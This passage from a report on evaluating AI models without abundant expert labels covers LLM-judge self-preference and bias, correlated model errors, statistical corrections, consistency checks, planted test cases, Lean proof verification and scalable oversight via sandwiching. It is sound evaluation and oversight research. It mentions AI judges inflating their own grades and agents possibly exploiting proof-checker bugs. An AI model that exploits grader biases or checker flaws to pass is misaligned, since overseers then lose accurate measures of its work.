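Evaluators should choose a judge by rules they set beforehand. *JHealthBench-L* excluded any candidate judge that gave the same grade less than 90 percent of the time over three runs, or that produced too many unreadable or cut-off grades. If the judge and a model under test come from the same developer, the paper also reports that model's rank under a second judge.

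The check itself uses up expert time, and *Metric Match*, a method from Unell and colleagues, reduces the number of labels it needs. It works as follows:

1. Several other language models grade every answer.
2. Software draws 20 random subsets of the answers.
3. It picks the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to their agreement over the whole collection.
4. Experts grade only that subset.

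One way to choose which items experts label is to pick a subset that is typical of how models disagree with each other. Across 15 datasets, this method needed 32.5 percent fewer expert labels than random selection, and it saved up to $1,042 on a medical dataset. It assumes that the subset is also typical of how the AI judge disagrees with experts. If all the models share a blind spot, the subset may miss it.

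### Style, length and order

A judge can agree well with physicians overall and still favor particular models. Pombal and colleagues tested for this bias first on tasks where software could verify every criterion, such as whether a program passes a test. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to make this mistake with its own answers, even though 97 percent of its verdicts were correct.

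When a model gives its own answers high grades, a preference for its own style is probably only part of the reason. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it the same way when grading that program. A high grade may also be deserved, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted grade from the judge's grade and counts only the excess as self-preference.

On HealthBench, self-preference changed scores by up to ten points. GPT-5 rated its own answers about four points higher than a committee of judges did. Negative criteria and those about communication or emergency referrals were especially vulnerable to self-preference. Some models, including Llama 4 Maverick, graded their own answers more harshly than others'. These figures use the majority vote of five model judges as the standard, so they don't measure how far the judges' grades were from physicians' grades.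 In a separate test where software could determine the right answers, committees reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) measured other biases in five models on general chatbot questions. Style had the largest effect, with a bias of 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the judge. Three judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The order of the two answers had an effect of at most 0.04, but in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred whichever answer came second. Results for one model may not apply to another, so evaluators need to test the judge they intend to use. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts largely removes the order effect.

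Rubrics avoid the order problem because the judge sees one answer at a time, but a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Wu and colleagues found that penalizing excess length hardly changed the ranking of models.

Judges also differ in strictness. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared GPT-5.1 as a judge with one its developers had aligned with physicians. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models, and some models changed rank.

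### Mistakes that models share

Shared mistakes are harder to detect than a preference for long answers, because the answers don't look unusual. Suppose model A is right on 80 of 100 cases and model B on 85, and the judge passes every right answer. Model A makes many of the same mistakes as the judge, so the judge passes 10 of A's 20 wrong answers. Model B makes different mistakes, and the judge passes only 3 of its 15 wrong answers. The judge therefore gives A a score of 90 and B a score of 88, although B is more accurate.

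Two studies suggest that this danger is real. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. If a question has three wrong options, they would match a third of the time by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known link, matched on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

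More recent results from NOHARM indicate that models from different developers still differ enough to be useful. When one model reviewed another's treatment plan, the result scored 2.6 points higher on average than when a model reviewed its own. The choice of final reviewer mattered more, so a committee of varied but weak judges is a poor substitute for a good judge.

How a judge's mistakes overlap with the models' mistakes can matter more than how many it makes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might be right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, model A on the same 80 and five more, and model B on the same 80 and 15 more. Model B is more accurate, but if the judge's answers serve as the key, it scores only 85. Model A scores 95, because it matches the judge on the 80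 questions and on the 15 that both get wrong. In contrast, a judge that was right just 60 percent of the time, but chose its wrong answers at random, kept models in almost exactly the right order on a multiple-choice test.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of expert labels to remove the judge's bias from the average score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for any science where predictions are plentiful and good measurements are scarce. For averages, it is the same formula that survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

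Let 1 stand for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Experts label a random sample of cases, and the judge grades those cases and many others:

estimated accuracy = average machine grade on the unlabeled cases + average of (expert label − machine grade) on the labeled cases

Suppose the judge passes 86 percent of 10,000 unlabeled answers. On 200 labeled answers, it passes 88 percent and the experts pass 82 percent, so it is too lenient by about six points. The estimate is 86 − 6 = 80 percent. The experts' labels alone would have given 82 percent, but the judge's higher pass rate on the labeled answers suggests that they were slightly easier than the rest.

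The estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased. If the judge is six points too lenient, the first term will be about six points too high, and the second will subtract about six points. This holds only if the expert-labeled cases are a random sample from the same kind of cases the judge grades, and if the evaluator stopped changing the judge before using the labels. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's instructions until its grades match the 200 labels needs new labels for the correction.

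The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. In the next example, the model's true accuracy is 80 percent, and the judge disagrees with the experts on 10 percent of cases, equally often in each direction.

| | Judge says right | Judge says wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says right | 75% | 5% | 80% |
| Expert says wrong | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

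With 200 expert labels and no judge, the standard error is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 points

With the judge, the uncertainty comes from the two terms of the estimate. The gap between expert and machine is +1 in 5 percent of cases, −1 in another 5 percent and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.10. The variance of the machine grades is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With 10,000 unlabeled cases, the standard error is:

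√(0.10 / 200 + 0.16 / 10,000) = 2.3 points

Experts working alone would have needed about 310 labels to do as well.

Giving the judge less weight improves the result further. The estimate can also be written as:

estimated accuracy = expert average + *w* × (machine average on the unlabeled cases − machine average on the labeled cases)

A weight *w* of 1 gives the original formula, and 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. The best weight depends on the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of grades move together. Here both say "right" in 75 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent if they were unrelated, so the covariance is 0.11. The best weight is then:

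*w* = covariance / [(1 + labeled / unlabeled) × variance of the machine grades] = 0.11 / (1.02 × 0.16) = 0.67

This lowers the standard error to 2.1 points, so the 200 labels give about the same precision as 370 expert labels alone. Oncologists cost $390 per case in *CancerGUIDE*, and at that rate the additional 170 labels would have cost about $66,000.

The table repeats the calculation for better and worse judges, again with 200 expert labels and 10,000 machine grades.

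| Judge disagrees with experts on | Worth in expert labels, full weight | Worth in expert labels, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of cases | 1,380 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 600 | 660 |
| 10% | 310 | 370 |
| 20% | 160 | 230 |

In the last row, using the judge at full weight is worse than ignoring it. More machine grades would help very little. With a million instead of 10,000, the 200 expert labels in the 10 percent row would be worth about 380 labels instead of 370, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having so few expert labels.

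### Why a judge rarely beats twice the data

Combining expert labels with machine grades helps least where evaluators most need help, which is with new models that may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of combining the two sets of right-or-wrong grades can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many machine grades there are.

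The proof has two parts. First, the largest possible gain is 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the expert and machine grades. Second, ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. The gain therefore can't exceed two.

A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any expert time. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 cases and the judge agrees with the experts on 95. At best, the judge flags all five wrong answers and five right ones, so half of its flags are false alarms. Combined with this judge's grades, 200 expert labels are worth about 380. But a judge that passes every answer also agrees with the experts on 95 cases, and it adds no information.

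If the judge is right only on cases that the model also gets right, the limit is even lower, and 200 labels are worth at most 225.

The earlier example falls outside the theorem's condition because the judge agreed with the experts on 90 percent of cases, while the model was right on only 80 percent. The gain in that example was still slightly below two, but it was more than three when the judge disagreed with the experts on 5 percent of cases. In general, the upper limit on the gain rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to eight if it makes a quarter as many.

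Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible gains on existing tests. With right-or-wrong grades, the gain was below two, often far below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped, but the gain stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it was judging. The models they used are now old, but the proof applies to any judge, including cheaper human graders.

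An evaluator can avoid the limit if grading is much easier than answering. A model that couldn't plan a patient's treatment may still be able to check whether a plan mentions kidney function, so a good rubric can make a weak judge useful. The modest agreement between judges and physicians on HealthBench suggests that rubric grading isn't always that easy.

### Choosing which answers experts grade

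Later work has tried to improve estimates by changing how evaluators choose the cases to label. In the example, the judge passes 8,000 of 10,000 answers and fails 2,000. The evaluator could have experts grade a random 160 of the passed answers and 40 of the failed ones, then average the 200 labels. Experts approve about 94 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second, so labels vary less within the groups, on average, than across the whole collection. The standard error is 2.1 points, the same as with the best weighting, and the evaluator needs no correction formula.

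Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* on three collections of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. They sorted answers into ten bands by machine score and sampled each band in proportion to its size. Correcting the result with the machine scores then reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5 percent. The two methods mostly use the same information, so the gain from using both is less than the sum of their separate gains.

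Sampling some bands more heavily sometimes improved the estimate and sometimes made it worse, because the judge could be confident about answers on which people disagreed. Methods that used early labels to decide where to sample next could produce 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the simple version. They also found that more accurate scores for each system didn't always make it easier to pick the best one, so an evaluator who needs a ranking should test the method on rankings.

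Another option is to measure how often the judge passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones, then use both rates to estimate the model's accuracy from the judge's overall pass rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both rates from a small labeled set, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets them differ between kinds of answers. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), this method is more precise than expert grading alone only for some combinations of judge and model accuracy.

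In *HERO*, Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate these rates from earlier rounds of testing, so the current round needs no expert labels. This assumes that graders make the same kinds of mistakes on new models as on old ones. The judge in the example passes 94 percent of right answers and 25 percent of wrong ones. Suppose the next model is 90 percent accurate but makes subtler mistakes, and the judge passes 40 percent of its wrong answers. Using the old rates would then give an estimated accuracy of about 92 percent. A small random sample of new expert labels would guard against this error, and matters most when the new model is much better than the old ones or comes from the judge's developer.

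### When the expert labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the expert labels as correct. The earlier model was right 98 percent of the time but scored 88.4 percent against the experts' labels. A perfect judge would give it 98 percent, and on the labeled cases the judge's grades would be 9.6 points higher than the experts'. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 9.6 points and return 88.4 percent, which is wrong. Adding machine grades can make this wrong score look more precise.

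Evaluators can reduce this problem by spending the savings on better labels. With the best weighting, about 107 labels give the same precision as 200, so a budget for 200 readings would pay for nearly two readings of each of the 107 cases.

Detecting mistakes that all the experts make still requires stronger evidence than their opinions, such as biopsies. With 100 biopsies, the standard error for the 98 percent model would be 1.4 points, whereas with expert opinions the model would score about 88 percent, however many were collected. Adding machine grades can make an estimate from a few biopsies more precise, as it does with expert opinions, if the patients who had biopsies are a random sample or the evaluator knows each patient's chance of having one.

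## Testing a model without an answer key

Panels, biopsies and chargebacks supply right answers for some cases. Without such answers, an evaluator can still look for contradictions between the model's answers, plant test cases with known answers, or have a computer check the work. These methods don't require an expert to judge each case, so they help when experts are scarce. They can also expose errors that experts would have missed, but each method covers much less than an answer key would.

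### Answers that cannot all be right

Suppose a model gives a patient a 60 percent chance of having an infection, a 50 percent chance that the infection, if there is one, has spread to the blood, and a 40 percent chance of having an infection that has spread to the blood. The first two figures imply that the third should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent, so at least one of the three is wrong. An evaluator can tell this without examining the patient, but can't tell from the figures alone which one is wrong, because changing the 40 to 30 would make them consistent, and so would changing the 60 to 80.

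*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes this check. It measures a contradiction by how much a gambler could win from the model whatever happens. With ordinary bets at the model's own odds, the gambler in this example always wins ten cents:

| Gambler's bet | No infection | Infection, not in blood | Infection in blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells, for 40¢, a ticket paying $1 if the infection is in the blood | +40¢ | +40¢ | −60¢ |
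| Buys, for 30¢, a ticket paying 50¢ if there is an infection | −30¢ | +20¢ | +20¢ |
| Buys, for 50¢, a ticket paying $1 if the infection has spread, with a refund if there is no infection | 0¢ | −50¢ | +50¢ |
| Total | +10¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ |

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculates the largest win per dollar staked that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. This number is also a lower limit on the model's error. If it is 0.20, every consistent set of probabilities differs from the model's by at least 20 percentage points for at least one event. The true probabilities are consistent, so at least one of the model's must be off by at least that much.

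The upper limit on a model's accuracy is easier to calculate for yes-or-no answers. If a model reads 1,000 scans twice, with the question reworded the second time, and contradicts itself on 80 of them, at least 80 of its 2,000 answers are wrong. Its accuracy can't be above 96 percent, regardless of expert opinion. There is no matching lower limit, because a model that never contradicts itself could be wrong every time.

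### Chess, forecasts and bail

Programmers have long tested software this way and call it metamorphic testing. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed the method for models whose answers people can't grade.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" first tests Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, Leela put the chance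 at zero. A beginner can see that the two ratings can't both be right, even though no grandmaster could reliably grade Leela's moves.

Large errors of this kind were rare, so random testing is a slow way to find them. An evolutionary search, which generated new positions from those with the largest errors, found up to nine times as many as random testing. Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

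For forecasts, Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models about events years away and counted strong contradictions.

| What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that something will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a record or a running total never go backward | 42.0% | 16.0% |
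| Two ways of calculating the chance of A and B match | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worst partly because the paper scores it by the square root of the gap. A gap of just over four points therefore counts as strong in that row, compared with 20 points in the first two rows.

These models are long out of date, but one result still matters for test design. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but contradictions between reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. Improvement on one check did not carry over to the others. Evaluators should therefore keep some checks private, because a developer who trains a model to pass the published ones may get a model that passes only those.

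In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 real suspects, and then for the same suspects with their criminal records made better or worse. In 78 cases (5 percent), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was made worse. Hardly anyone would defend that pattern, even though lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail.

### Whether consistent models are more accurate

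Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on stock prices, where the outcomes later became known. For each of 100 combinations of stock and day, they asked each model for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a small rise or any rise at all. A gambler betting against the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, could guarantee an average win of 0.2 cents per dollar, compared with 20 cents against the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. At least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities was therefore wrong by 20 percentage points on average.

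The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. An evaluator who must choose a model before the outcomes are known therefore has some reason to prefer the more consistent one. However, the evidence comes from one task, and several of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores. The correlation could also disappear once developers train for consistency.

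Inconsistency depended heavily on the prompt, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. Evaluators should therefore run the checks with the prompts and background information that the model will get in real use.

### Checks for diagnosis and fraud

A useful check needs a rule that always holds and that a non-specialist can verify. The table lists some candidates, including one about earlier fraud that adapts the bail test.

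| Task | Change to the case or question | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Mirror the scan | A finding on the left moves to the right |
| Diagnosis | Reword the notes, or convert pounds to kilograms | The diagnosis stays the same |
| Diagnosis | Ask about pneumonia, then about bacterial pneumonia | The second is no more likely than the first |
| Fraud | Add a confirmed fraud to the account's history | The risk score doesn't fall |
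| Fraud | Ask about a dispute within 30 days, then within 90 | The second is at least as likely as the first |
| Fraud | List the same facts in a different order | The score stays the same |

Some of these rules are less reliable than they seem. Banks usually replace a card after a confirmed fraud, and the new card may be safer, so the altered case has to state that the customer kept the old one. In medicine, an evaluator might require that adding a serious illness never lowers a patient's predicted risk of death. The pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma would have failed that check, although its predictions matched the hospital's records. An evaluator should therefore have someone review a sample of the violations before counting them all as errors.

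### Consistent and wrong

A model that has learned a false rule will often apply it consistently. If it mistakes a particular harmless shadow for a tumor, it will probably make the same mistake on the mirrored scan and after any rewording of the prompt. A model that calls every scan clear passes nearly every check in the table. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly consistent.

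Koser, Kirscher and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?*, asked Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, which lung contained a nodule (a small lump) at least 20 mm wide. It named the wrong lung 89 percent of the time. When they mirrored the scans, it switched its answer 92 percent of the time, as it should. It was probably taking the left of the picture for the patient's left, but radiologists view scans with the patient's left on the right. The mirror check alone would have made the model look reliable. The researchers knew its answers were wrong only because they had put the nodules there themselves.

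### Lesions inserted into scans

An evaluator who adds an artificial lesion to a healthy patient's scan knows the right answer for certain. This helps both when experts are scarce and when they make mistakes, because the evaluator knows the lesion is there even if it is too small or faint for any radiologist to see.

Koser and colleagues inserted nodules, fluid around the lung (an effusion) and air around the lung (a pneumothorax) into 55 chest CTs. They asked seven public AI models whether each finding was present and recorded how strongly each model favored "yes". They gave each model the original scan, the edited scan and, for most findings, a sham edit that disturbed the same part of the image without adding a lesion. A model passed if it consistently scored the scan with the added lesion higher than the original and any sham edit.

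They also ran the test in reverse by erasing real nodules from scans in a public collection called CT-RATE. The last column gives the AUC for distinguishing patients with nodules from those without, before and after the nodules were erased.

| Model | Smallest solid nodule detected | Smallest effusion detected | AUC before and after erasing real nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CT | 5 mm | 50 ml | 0.93, 0.82 |
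| MedGemma 1.5 | 12 mm | 50 ml | 0.76, 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL | 12 mm | 400 ml | 0.56, 0.56 |
| CT-CHAT | None, up to 30 mm | 50 ml | 0.71, 0.71 |

CT-CHAT was trained on scans from the same collection, and an ordinary test would have suggested that it detected nodules fairly well. But its score stayed the same after the nodules were removed, and it did not respond to any of the nodules that the researchers added. It must have been relying on something else in the scans, perhaps other signs of disease that often accompany nodules. More accurate labels would not have revealed this, because CT-CHAT's answers matched the patients' condition more often than chance.

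Planted cases are evidence only about the kind of case planted. CT-CHAT, for example, detected effusions as small as 50 ml, so a tester who planted only fluid would have rated it among the best. The three models missing from the table also responded to effusions but not to nodules of any size.

A model can detect planted lesions without being a useful test for patients. MedGemma's score rose for 94 percent of the 20 mm nodules, but its AUC for distinguishing scans with such a nodule from scans without one was only 0.72. The increase was small compared with the differences between patients' scores, so many healthy patients still scored higher than patients with a nodule.

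### When the planted case is unrealistic

A model may respond to traces of the editing rather than to the lesion. In the pneumothorax test, the sham edit alone changed the scores of four models, and without that comparison MedGemma would have appeared to detect pneumothoraces. In *LesionStudio* (2026), a physician found 26 of 30 lesions inserted into nuclear medicine scans and couldn't distinguish them from real ones, but software can pick up traces of editing that a physician can't see.

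The opposite problem occurs when an image generator fails to render a lesion properly. *NodMAISI* (2025) ran a nodule detector on real and computer-generated CT scans. Among nodules under 10 mm, it found all 43 real ones, 30 of 43 from one image generator, and 2 of 43 from another. An evaluator who had used only the second generator's scans would have blamed the detector for misses that the generator caused.

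Planted nodules may also be too easy to detect. When Koser and colleagues transplanted 30 real nodules from other patients, the three models that could detect nodules responded to 27, 17 and 14 of them. Their responses were weaker on average than those to artificial nodules of similar size. Scores on planted and real lesions had a rank correlation of 0.79 across models and findings, but only 0.57 within a single type of finding. Planted lesions are therefore better for finding what a model can't detect at all than for choosing between two models that can both detect it.

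Simulation gives the tester more control. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (2023) built 1,200 digital breasts with masses of chosen size and density, and simulated their mammograms at different radiation doses. A tester can use these images to find the density or dose at which a model starts to fail. Doing the same with real images would require a very large number of patients.

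### Threats in baggage and simulated fraud

Many airports test their screeners by projecting stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. In the European Union, screeners who catch too few must retrain. Screeners at one airport caught 88 percent of these threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

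That may overstate how many real weapons they would catch. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. Based on their ratings, an estimated 34 percent of all such images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8 percent when it placed the threat in a bag. An evaluator could get a more believable figure by counting only the threats placed in bags.

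The average hit rate also depends on which threats the system projects. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* found that detection differed markedly between types of threat, and homemade bombs were among the hardest to find. An airport that projected more guns and fewer bombs would probably report a higher hit rate with the same screeners.

A fraud team can create test cases with known answers by making payments with its own test cards in a pattern that imitates stolen ones. Suppose it plants 200 of these payments and the model flags 180, a sensitivity of 90 percent. If stolen cards make up 60 percent of the company's fraud and the team plants no other kind, the model's overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 54 percent, if it misses all other fraud, to 94 percent, if it catches all of it. Planting 2,000 more would hardly narrow that range.

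The team can't use planted frauds to measure precision, because it decides how many there are. It also can't plant a scheme that only the fraudsters have thought of, although a random audit may find one. Planting is most useful as a regular check that a new version of the model still catches the kinds of fraud the old one did.

### Running code and checking proofs

A computer can sometimes check a model's answer. If a model writes a program, the evaluator can run it on inputs for which the right output is known. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to judge the code, but it tests only those inputs. A program that calculates drug doses could pass 50 tests on adults and still calculate a dangerous dose for a newborn.

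A formal proof covers every case. Mathematicians can write one as code in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the ones before. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone could follow it, so Lean can grade work that no available expert is able to judge.

OpenAI tested a model without an answer key at scale on October 6, 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code.

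The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but in Lean the next step would no longer follow and the kernel would reject the proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

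### What a person still has to check

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* points out that the statement may still not mean what the mathematician intended.

Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean uses its built-in natural numbers, which include zero. That makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

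That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the false version. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

The code may also prove a true statement that isn't the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily take the conjecture as verified.

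Some formal statements take much more work to check than others. When Anthropic's Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, it generated 13 million lines of code. Anthropic reports that people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal, which any mathematician who knows Lean can check. The statement in the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked. That evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because most mistakes in a definition, but not necessarily all, would make such an intricate theorem false.

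The kernel can have bugs too. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a proof must pass checks by several independently written programs. One of them, con-leche, has its own formal proof of consistency. Its developer, Breitner (2026), reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being told to. For now, a misread statement seems a bigger risk than a faulty kernel.

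With a proof checker such as Lean, an expert only has to read one statement and its definitions instead of following a whole proof. "This patient has appendicitis" can't be written as a formal statement to prove, so a proof checker can't grade a diagnosis. Software can still check parts of a medical or fraud report, such as whether the dose matches the patient's weight, whether the payments add up to the stated total, and whether a cited paper exists.

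### Questions that nobody has answered

Most tests consist of questions that somebody has already answered, so they can't show whether a model knows more than people do. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, built a benchmark from 500 unsolved questions instead. They selected them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from mathematics to science fiction:

1. Simple rules cut about three million unanswered questions to 33,916. A question had to be at least two years old and have plenty of views and votes but no answers.
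2. Language models removed questions that were unclear, too easy or impossible to answer objectively, which left 7,685.
3. People reviewed those and chose 500.

With no answer key, the team used model judges to screen the answers. In one check, a judge worked out what question an answer seemed to address and compared it with the real question. In others, the judge looked for errors of fact or logic and assessed whether the answer was correct and complete. The judge repeated each check three times, and a single "no" was enough to reject the answer.

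Nie and colleagues tested the screening on 500 difficult exam questions with known answers. The most precise version passed an answer only if two models both accepted it. It passed about 40 answers, of which 16 were right, and rejected 49 other right answers. The ranking of models also changed erratically from one judge to another, so the researchers warn against building leaderboards from the screening alone.

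The best model got an answer past the screening on 15 percent of the unsolved questions. Across all models, 144 questions had an answer that passed. People were able to check 91 of them and found ten correct answers, or 11 percent. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references that the screening had missed.

The success rate was probably lower than in the trial because right answers were rarer, which lowers precision, as in screening for a rare disease. In the trial, 13 percent of the answers were right, and the two-model version passed about 25 percent of the right answers and 5.5 percent of the wrong ones. If only 2 percent of 1,000 answers were right, it would pass about five right answers and 54 wrong ones.

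The models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably solve more of the questions. But a better model would also produce more answers that need checking, and the number of people who can check them is limited. Nie and colleagues had no human verdict for the other 53 questions with a passing answer.

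## Helping people judge answers they could not have produced

People can sometimes check an answer that they couldn't have produced. If a model reports a small lung nodule and marks the CT slice where it appears, a radiologist who missed the nodule can look at that slice again. A mathematician who failed for years to find a proof may need only an hour to check a short one. In such cases, people can keep grading a model after it becomes more accurate than they are. If non-experts can do the checking, this also helps when experts are scarce.

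Checking an answer is often no easier than producing one. A radiologist can't confirm that a scan is clear without reading all of it again, and will probably miss the same things as before. A six-month treatment plan may include a dose that looks normal but damages the kidneys in the fifth month. Checking can even be harder than answering. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models often can't show what is wrong with a subtly faulty program, even when they can write a correct one.

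Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. To help people judge these models' answers, researchers have mainly tried splitting an answer into parts people can check, using a critic model to point out flaws, and having two models debate.

### Sandwiching

An evaluator can measure whether help works only on questions with known answers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out a test design for this called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the groups as non-experts, who can't do the task or supervise the model unaided, and experts, who can reliably evaluate the result. A test runs as follows:

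1. The evaluator chooses questions that the experts can answer and the non-experts can't, and keeps the experts' answers aside.
2. The non-experts judge the model's answers, using the help under test.
3. The evaluator scores their judgments against the experts' answers.
4. The evaluator compares that score with what the non-experts achieve without help and what the model achieves alone.

If non-experts score 60 percent alone and 80 percent with help, and experts score 90 percent, the help has closed two-thirds of the gap.

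But people can beat both comparison scores without any skill at judging answers. Suppose they know the answers to 30 of 100 four-way questions and guess the rest, which gives them a score of 47.5 percent on average. The model is right on 75 percent of the questions they know and 75 percent of the others. If they trust themselves on the 30 and copy the model on the other 70, they will score 82.5 percent on average, without catching any of the model's mistakes on the questions they couldn't answer.

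In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant outscored both the assistant and their own unaided attempts. They may have succeeded partly by using what they knew and copying the assistant's answers to the rest. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to be right. That pattern fits this strategy, although harder questions may also have led to longer chats. The strategy will stop working once models can correctly answer every question that people can answer unaided.

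Recchia and colleagues then ran their own test with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The 192 participants answered 55 percent of questions correctly on their own and 71 percent after questioning the model. The model alone answered 75 percent correctly, so participants would have done better by copying all its answers, as would the doctors who scored below the AI they were using. Sandwiching studies should always report the score participants would have gotten by copying the model.

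### Splitting an answer into parts

A model can make a long answer checkable by breaking it into separate claims and citing the evidence for each. A person then checks each claim against its evidence, and a rule fixed in advance combines the results into a verdict.

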